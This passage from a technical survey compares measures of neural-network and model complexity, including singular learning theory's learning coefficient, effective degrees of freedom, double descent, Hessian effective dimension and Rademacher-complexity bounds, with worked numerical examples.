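The formulas for free energy and Bayesian error hold in the limit of large $n$, and a large network may be far from that limit. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) accepts that the asymptotic formula eventually holds for a fixed network, but argues that the formula's error at realistic sample sizes can be very large when the network has many parameters.

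The learning coefficient can greatly overstate the free energy at realistic sample sizes. Suppose that a parameter $b$ between $-1$ and $1$ adds $10^{-6}b^2$ to the error. In the limit of large $n$, it counts as a full dimension and adds $\frac12\log n$ to the free energy. But with 60,000 examples, even the largest value of $b$ lowers the probability of the data by only 6%, so $b$ actually adds about 0.02. A million such parameters would add about 20,000, while the formula gives 5.5 million. The learning coefficient correctly handles directions that are exactly flat to second order, but like the Jacobian rank, it counts a very weak quadratic direction the same as a strong one.

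In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objects to using the theory to explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse considers the limit of infinite data uninteresting because classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions there, and sees the puzzle as why networks predict well from relatively few examples. Skalse also objects that the theory leaves out most of the prior and the details of the parameter map, which together determine which functions a learner prefers. A function with a low $\lambda$ takes up a large share of the parameter volume near it, but it need not be simple or likely to be true.

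Skalse's own example is a polynomial with 15 parameters,

$$\theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4,$$

for which Skalse argues that $x^4$ has a lower $\lambda$ than the constant function 1. The volume count does not confirm this. Each of the five coefficients must be within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its true value. The volume for which this holds shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, whether the true value is zero or not. So $\lambda = 5/2$ for both functions, and the logarithms favour the constant.

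In their reply to Skalse, Lau and colleagues still agree with the general point that $\lambda$ measures complexity relative to a particular model, and they give a clear example. A single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 mixes two functions, $w^8f_1 + (1 - w^8)f_2$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is $1/2$ if the true function is $f_1$ and $1/16$ if it is $f_2$, so this model needs less data to learn the random table. Lau and colleagues suspect that realistic networks favour functions that are simple in a broader sense, but they leave the question open.

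In the discussion below Skalse's post, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both papers on estimating the coefficient, separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, and Murfet considers that the theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, and Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain this. It does reduce the question to three numbers. If the learner draws one setting at random from the reweighted distribution instead of averaging over all of them, its expected error is about

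$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest error the model can reach and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the predictions vary between draws. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\nu = \lambda$. The excess error is then twice that of the averaged prediction, the same factor that Maillard and colleagues found for single runs of gradient descent. An explanation of generalisation would have to show why all three numbers are small for networks trained on natural data.

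A more common objection is that people train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian averaging. Skalse disagrees, arguing that experiments show that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling favour similar functions. But Lau and colleagues write that there is a rigorous link between $\lambda$ and the functions a learner prefers only in the Bayesian case.

Cullen and colleagues apply the learning coefficient to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only after much longer training. The number of training examples $n$ stays fixed throughout, so a formula for what happens as $n$ grows cannot predict when the network will start to generalise. In their account, the coefficient determines which of two solutions with equal training loss a Bayesian learner would prefer, and the dynamics of gradient descent determine when the network moves from one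 to the other. They calculated coefficients for memorising and generalising solutions of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In their experiments, the coefficient estimated during training tracked when the network began to generalise.

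## Degrees of freedom that a fitted model uses, and learning without finite dimension

The measures so far describe a class of functions, or one parameter setting and the settings near it. When two procedures train the same class on the same data, one can follow every label closely while the other smooths away most of the variation. Statisticians measure this difference with effective degrees of freedom.

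### How closely predictions follow their own labels

Fix $n$ inputs and suppose that each label is $y_i = \mu_i + e_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true value and the errors $e_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A training procedure turns the labels into predictions $\hat y_1, \ldots, \hat y_n$ at the same inputs. Its effective degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i).$$

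Janson, Fithian and Hastie credit this definition to Bradley Efron in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013). In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed a version for any modelling procedure. His version adds up how fast each average prediction changes when the true value at its own input changes. The two versions are equal when the errors are normally distributed.

A procedure that ignores the labels has zero degrees of freedom. A procedure that predicts the average training label everywhere has one, because each of the $n$ labels has weight $1/n$ in its own prediction, and these weights sum to one. A procedure that returns every training label unchanged has $n$.

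The covariance matters because it equals half the gap between two errors. Compare the squared error on a training label, $(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, with the squared error on a fresh label at the same input. Expanding the training error gives

$$(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 = e_i^2 + (\mu_i - \hat y_i)^2 + 2e_i(\mu_i - \hat y_i).$$

The last term averages to $-2\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$. For a fresh label it averages to zero, because the prediction cannot depend on the error in that label. Summed over all examples, the error on fresh labels therefore exceeds the training error by $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}$ on average. This holds exactly for any procedure and any sample size, but only for new labels at the old inputs.

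### Least squares and ridge regression

In linear regression, the matrix $X$ has one row per example and one column per parameter. Least squares projects the label vector $y$ onto the space that the columns span, so $\hat y = Hy$ for a projection matrix $H$. The covariance of $y_i$ with $\hat y_i$ is $\sigma^2H_{ii}$, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. For a projection, this sum is the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is $p$ if the columns are linearly independent. The model $(a + b)x$ has two identical columns, so its degrees of freedom are 1, the same as $m$.

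Ridge regression adds a penalty, $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared parameters, to the sum of squared errors. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_p$ be the singular values of $X$. Each belongs to one direction in parameter space and measures how strongly a step in that direction changes the predictions. Least squares reproduces the labels' component along each direction in full. Ridge regression keeps only the fraction $s_j^2/(s_j^2 + \alpha)$ of it, so

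$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \alpha}.$$

Take ten parameters, a penalty of 25 and singular values that shrink about threefold at each step:

| Singular value | Fraction kept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003 | under 0.001 in total |
| **Sum** | **3.08** |

The model has ten parameters and a function space of dimension 10, but the ridge fit uses about three degrees of freedom. With 50 examples and noise of variance 1, the average squared error on fresh labels exceeds the training error by $2 \times 3.08/50 = 0.12$. Reducing the penalty to zero gives least squares, which uses 10 degrees of freedom and has a gap of 0.40. A penalty of 10,000 lowers the degrees of freedom to 0.6.

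Unlike this count, the rank of the Jacobian gives a singular value of 0.003 the same weight as one of 100. A low count does not guarantee a low error. If the true function lies mostly along the fourth direction, the ridge fit keeps only 26% of the component in that direction, so the training error is high and the error on fresh labels is slightly higher.

### Double descent

Traditionally, a model's error on new data was expected to follow a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error first falls, because the model can approximate the true function more closely, and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different pattern, double descent, in which the error peaks near the point where the model can just fit all $n$ training labels, then falls again with more parameters.

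Effective degrees of freedom at the training inputs cannot explain the second fall. Every model that fits its training labels exactly has $\hat y_i = y_i$, and therefore $n$ degrees of freedom, however many parameters it has. All such models also make the same predictions at the training inputs, so they have the same error on fresh labels there.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) defines an effective number of parameters that can be measured at new inputs as well as at the training inputs. It applies to methods whose prediction at any input $x$ is a weighted sum of the $n$ training labels, $g_1(x)y_1 + \cdots + g_n(x)y_n$. The effective number of parameters is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. For a least-squares fit with $p$ linearly independent features, it equals $p$ at the training inputs. For a method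 that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest examples, it is $n/k$, so averaging five neighbours among 10,000 examples counts as 2,000 parameters even though the method fits no parameters.

Linear regression shows how the count can rise and fall. Suppose the inputs consist of $p$ independent, normally distributed features. Below $p = n$, the method is ordinary least squares. Above it, infinitely many parameter settings fit the labels exactly, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. The average count at new inputs is then $np/(n - p - 1)$ below the threshold and $n^2/(p - n - 1)$ above it. With 100 examples:

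| Parameters $p$ | Count at training inputs | Average count at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Near the threshold there is little or no choice among exact fits, and fitting exactly takes huge weights that magnify the noise. Extra features allow exact fits with smaller weights, so the model with 1,000 parameters passes on as little noise as the one with 10. With 1,000 parameters, however, 100 examples recover on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true parameter vector.

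Curth and colleagues re-examined three of Belkin's experiments that do not involve neural networks, using 10,000 MNIST images. In each, they found that the way of adding parameters changed exactly at the peak. For decision trees, which predict by sorting inputs into leaves, Belkin's team first added leaves to a single tree, then averaged more and more trees once that tree could grow no further. The boosting experiment, which added small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, also switched to averaging separate models.

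In linear regression, the switch between ways of adding parameters is hidden. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution with $p > n$ features is a least-squares fit on $n$ features constructed from the inputs without using the labels. Adding raw features beyond $n$ improves these constructed features but does not increase the number fitted. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from one way of adding parameters to the other, and could produce several peaks by switching back and forth.

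In all three experiments, the effective number of parameters at new inputs stopped rising at the switch. Plotted against this number, the error followed U-shaped curves with no second descent. There was more than one such curve, because models with more trees or more raw features had lower error at the same setting of the first parameter. The effective number of parameters therefore removes the apparent paradox but does not predict the error by itself. For trees and boosting, the weights also depend on the labels, so the link between squared weights and noise is only approximate.

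### Counting the directions that the data determine in a network

A neural network's prediction is not a weighted sum of labels with an explicit formula, so the count of Curth and colleagues does not apply directly. An older approach uses the Hessian of the training loss. If its eigenvalues are $h_1, \ldots, h_p$ and $z$ is a positive constant, the effective dimension is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{h_j}{h_j + z}.$$

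This is the ridge formula with $h_j$ in place of $s_j^2$. David MacKay used it in the early 1990s to count the directions in a Bayesian neural network's parameter space that the data had determined.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the measure to explain double descent in deep networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and estimated the sum from 100 eigenvalues. Once the networks were wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, the effective dimension and the test loss both fell as width grew. Among networks of various widths and depths that fitted the training data, the deeper ones tended to have a lower effective dimension and a lower test loss.

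They also moved the 2,181 parameters of a small trained classifier. A large step along the 500 directions with the smallest eigenvalues left every point's label unchanged. A step about a hundred times shorter along the three directions with the largest eigenvalues moved the decision boundary substantially.

Effective dimension has two weaknesses. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights changes the eigenvalues but not the function, so one function can have many effective dimensions. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Curth and colleagues point out that in linear regression without a penalty, where $z$ tends to zero, the effective dimension becomes the smaller of $n$ and $p$. It therefore stays at $n$ throughout the second descent and can fall there only if $z$ is above zero.

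### Measuring a small network directly

Ye's definition can be applied without a formula for the predictions, by changing a label, retraining and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (February 2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer and labels of 0 or 1. For such labels, covariance divided by variance is exactly the average change in an example's predicted probability when that example's label changes from 0 to 1. Zhou and Landsittel flipped a tenth of the labels at a time and repeated the training many times.

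They generated 200 examples whose labels had no connection to the inputs. The networks had ten hidden neurons and a weak penalty on the size of the weights (0.01):

| Inputs | Weights | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yes/no | 41 | 3.7 |
| 4 yes/no | 61 | 15.1 |
| 8 yes/no | 101 | 124 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39 |
| 4 continuous | 61 | 100 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 |

Two yes/no inputs have only four combinations, so the network can output at most four different values, however many weights it has. Four yes/no inputs have 16 combinations, and the measured count is again just below that limit. The batch dimension is therefore at most 4 with two inputs and 16 with four.

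With eight continuous inputs, the count exceeds the number of weights and therefore also the function-space dimension $m$. A count of 178 for 200 examples means that flipping an example's label moves the network's prediction for that example by 0.89 on average, so the network has almost memorised random labels. Raising the penalty to 0.1 lowered the count to 116, still above 101.

Zhou and Landsittel compared this measure with one from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. For the largest network, the cross-validation figure was 404, twice the number of examples, and it varied far more between repetitions than the first measure did. The two measures agreed better when the model suited the data.

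Zhou and Landsittel also analysed 189 births, predicting low birth weight from eight predictors describing the mother. With the weak penalty of 0.01, a network with ten hidden neurons and all eight predictors used 125 degrees of freedom and had a cross-validation loss of 293. A model that ignored the predictors had a much lower loss, 117. With only the best two predictors, the same network used 9.3 degrees of freedom and its loss was 112. The lowest loss, 107, came from a network with two hidden neurons, three predictors and a stronger penalty (0.05), which used 6.1 degrees of freedom. But they chose these predictors after trying every subset of the eight, and the counts of 9.3 and 6.1 do not include the effect of that choice.

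### What searching costs

Choosing among models also fits the data. Suppose there are 100 examples and 100 candidate predictors, each affecting only one example, and every true value is zero. A procedure that picks the best predictor reproduces the label furthest from zero and predicts zero everywhere else. Its degrees of freedom are the average of the largest of 100 squared errors, divided by $\sigma^2$. For normally distributed errors that is about 7.7, although the final model has only one coefficient.

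*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) defines search degrees of freedom as the degrees of freedom a procedure uses beyond the number of variables it selects. With 100 predictors and no signal, a procedure that keeps every variable above a suitable threshold selects about 32 variables on average and uses about 80 degrees of freedom, of which about 48 come from searching. In a simulation with ten correlated predictors and 20 examples, the best subset had slightly under three variables on average and used about nine degrees of freedom.

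Searching for the best predictors uses more degrees of freedom when the choice is harder. When ten of the 100 predictors have very strong effects, a procedure that selects ten chooses the same ones every time, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. Selecting only five adds more than 30, because many sets of five fit about equally well and noise determines which one is selected.

The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, also selects variables. Searching for variables adds degrees of freedom, but the lasso shrinks the selected coefficients towards zero, which cancels this increase. Its degrees of freedom therefore equal the average number of variables it selects. Ridge regression keeps every variable, so it adds no degrees of freedom by searching.

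Ignoring the search for variables leads to errors in practice. Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn proposed a formula for the degrees of freedom of boosting that treats the sequence of chosen variables as fixed in advance. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, compared the formula's results with the true values in two examples and found that they were always too low, often by a wide margin. In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2008), Bühlmann and Hothorn agreed that the formula ignores the degrees of freedom used by the search.

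Janson and colleagues show that a fitted model's degrees of freedom have no upper limit. In their example, two observations have the same true value $A$, and the model can fit either one but not both. The procedure fits the larger label and predicts zero for the other. If $A$ is 10,000 and the noise has variance 1, a tiny difference between the two errors decides whether the predictions are about $(10{,}000, 0)$ or $(0, 10{,}000)$. The larger error is 0.564 on average, so the procedure uses about $0.564A$, or 5,640, degrees of freedom, compared with two for fitting both observations freely. Their simulation gave 5,630.

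If a model's possible predictions form a closed set that is not convex, its degrees of freedom can grow without limit as the noise shrinks. A set is not convex when the line segment between some two of its members leaves the set. Some true value outside such a set has two nearest points in it, and the fit keeps jumping between them however small the noise becomes. For convex sets, the dimension remains an upper bound on the degrees of freedom.

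The function spaces of most neural networks are not convex. For the squared network with 10 neurons, the dimension of 955 is therefore not an upper bound on the degrees of freedom of a fit when the true function lies outside the class.

Degrees of freedom measure how far the training error understates the error on fresh labels, not how well the model predicts. A very large count can correspond to a gap that is small relative to the errors. In the example with two labels, the total squared error on fresh labels exceeds the training error by about 11,300, but both errors are close to 100 million because the model has to miss one label completely.

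### Learning with infinitely many dimensions

Effective degrees of freedom can be small even when $m$ is large, but they describe a procedure on one set of inputs and give no guarantee for new ones. A limit on the size of the parameters can give a guarantee for a whole class of functions, even one of infinite dimension, through a quantity called Rademacher complexity.

Let $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$ be random signs, each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can match such signs:

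$$\mathcal R_n = \sup_{x_1, \ldots, x_n}\ \mathbb E\,\sup_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i f(x_i).$$

Here $\sup$ means the largest achievable value. A class containing one function has complexity 0, because random signs average out. A class of functions with outputs $\pm 1$ that shatters $n$ points has complexity 1. If the loss changes by no more than the output does, the largest amount by which the true error of any function in the class exceeds its training error is, on average, at most $2\mathcal R_n$.

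Consider the linear functions $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length at most $B$ and every input has length at most $R$. For given signs, the best $w$ points in the same direction as the sum $\xi_1x_1 + \cdots + \xi_nx_n$ and has length $B$. The complexity on these inputs is therefore $B/n$ times the average length of that sum. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and in the squared length the products $\xi_i\xi_j$ for different examples average to zero. Only $|x_1|^2 + \cdots + |x_n|^2$ remains, which is at most $nR^2$. Hence

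$$\mathcal R_n \le \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{nR^2} = \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With $B = 10$ and $R = 1$, 160,000 examples keep the average gap below 0.05, whether $w$ has ten entries or infinitely many. A bound of order $m/\varepsilon^2$ would require hundreds of millions of examples for the same gap in a million dimensions.

An infinite-dimensional case is easy to write down. Let $x$ be a single number and give it the features

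$$\phi_j(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\,\frac{x^j}{\sqrt{j!}}, \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The squares of the features add up to 1 for every $x$, so $R = 1$. The weighted sums of these features form an infinite-dimensional space that includes every polynomial multiplied by $e^{-x^2/2}$. Their signs can therefore label any finite set of points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is also infinite. Limiting the length of $w$ does not change that, because scaling $w$ down leaves every sign unchanged. The length-limited class still satisfies the bound $B/\sqrt n$.

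There is no conflict with the VC lower bounds, because the norm guarantee concerns a loss that varies gradually with the output, while a yes/no error counts a wrong sign however close the output is to zero. Suppose the class can produce every labelling of $n$ points with outputs at least $\gamma$ away from zero on the correct side. Then for every choice of labels $\pm1$, some allowed $w$ satisfies

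$$n\gamma \le w \cdot (y_1x_1 + \cdots + y_nx_n) \le B\,|y_1x_1 + \cdots + y_nx_n|.$$

For at least one choice of labels, the last length is at most $R\sqrt n$, so $n$ is at most $(BR/\gamma)^2$. This bound limits the number of confident labellings and takes the place of the dimension. The guarantee is useful only if some short $w$ separates the actual data with a reasonable margin.

The class $\sin(ax)$ is the reverse case. It has only one parameter, but for typical inputs and any list of signs, some value of $a$ brings the outputs arbitrarily close to those signs, so its Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n$ is 1 at every sample size.

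### Limits on the weights of a network

In 1998 Peter Bartlett applied this idea to neural networks in a paper subtitled "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". He considered two-layer networks with S-shaped activations in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most $A$, and derived an error bound that does not depend on the number of hidden neurons. With $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most an error estimate from the training data plus a term of order $A^3\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, ignoring further logarithmic factors.

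Rademacher complexity explains why the width drops out. A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of neurons, $a_1h_1(x) + \cdots + a_kh_k(x)$. If the absolute values of the outgoing weights add up to at most $A$, no such sum can match the random signs better than putting all the weight $A$ on the single best neuron. The complexity of the network is therefore at most $2A$ times that of one neuron, where the factor of 2 allows for negative outgoing weights. For ReLU neurons without biases whose incoming weights have length at most $B$, the network's complexity is at most $2ABR/\sqrt n$ at any width.

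Learning can require many more examples when the hidden outputs combine in a more general way. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, studied functions $f(Wx)$, where $W$ is a matrix and $f$ is any fixed function whose output changes by no more than its input does. They limited the Frobenius norm of $W$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to $B$. When $W$ has a single row, about $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for inputs of length at most 1. For a general matrix, a finite number of examples is enough however many rows and columns $W$ has, but that number is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable.

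The proof of the upper bound reduces the problem to a finite dimension. A matrix $W$ with Frobenius norm at most $B$ has at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values above $\varepsilon$, and dropping the rest changes $Wx$ by at most $\varepsilon$. At accuracy $\varepsilon$, $W$ can therefore be replaced by a matrix of rank at most $r = B^2/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover all the possible functions $f$ on an $r$-dimensional space is exponential in $r$. The proof of the lower bound uses an $f$ that acts as a lookup table. Different matrices send the inputs to well-separated points, and $f$ assigns each point whatever label is needed.

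Real networks do not start training with zero weights, so Magen and Shamir also limited the distance of $W$ from a fixed starting matrix $W_0$. For linear functions with one output, the starting point makes no difference. But for matrices and a general $f$, they proved that no guarantee independent of size is possible, even when $W_0$ stretches no input much.

An ordinary network is more restricted than this, because it applies the same activation to each neuron separately and adds the results. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir obtained a bound that depends on neither the width nor the number of inputs, even with a non-zero $W_0$. They do not know whether smoothness is necessary. For deeper networks with $W_0 = 0$, their bound does not depend on the network's size once the depth is fixed.

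A bound that does not depend on network size can still be large. In one such guarantee for deep networks, the rate at which $f$ can change is replaced by the product of the spectral norms of all layers after the first. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. If a network has ten layers and each later matrix has spectral norm 2, the product is 512. Its square appears in the exponent, where it multiplies $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ by about 262,000.

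Learning can also succeed when uniform convergence fails. Magen and Shamir used the result about non-zero starting matrices to construct a convex learning problem in which stochastic gradient descent finds a good solution, even though training error and true error are far apart for some other function in the class. A measure that depends only on the class does not capture this, because it must account for functions that the algorithm would never return.

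### What each measure depends on

The quantities in this account answer different questions partly because they take different things into consideration:

| Measure | Class | Data | Training algorithm | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count $p$ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Function-space dimension $m$ | Yes | No | No | No |
| VC dimension | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rademacher complexity | Yes | Inputs, or the worst inputs | No | No |
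| Learning coefficient | Yes | Yes | No | Only in its local form |
| Batch dimension | Yes | Inputs | No | Yes |
| Effective dimension from the Hessian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effective degrees of freedom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The parameter count also depends on how the class is parameterized, as do the learning coefficient and the Hessian measure. The two measures that involve the fitted parameters depend indirectly on the training algorithm, because the algorithm determines which parameters training ends at.

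Effective degrees of freedom are an average over all the labels the noise could have produced, so they describe the fitting procedure, not any single fit. For ridge regression, the value depends only on the inputs and the penalty. For a network or a search over subsets, it also depends on the unknown true function and the noise, so Zhou and Landsittel had to estimate it by retraining.

A measure that depends only on the function class can give a sample size before anyone collects data, but that sample size must be large enough for the hardest distribution and the worst function that fits the data. The batch dimension and the effective degrees of freedom can be much lower for an easy problem, but computing them requires the training inputs, so they cannot determine the number of examples in advance.
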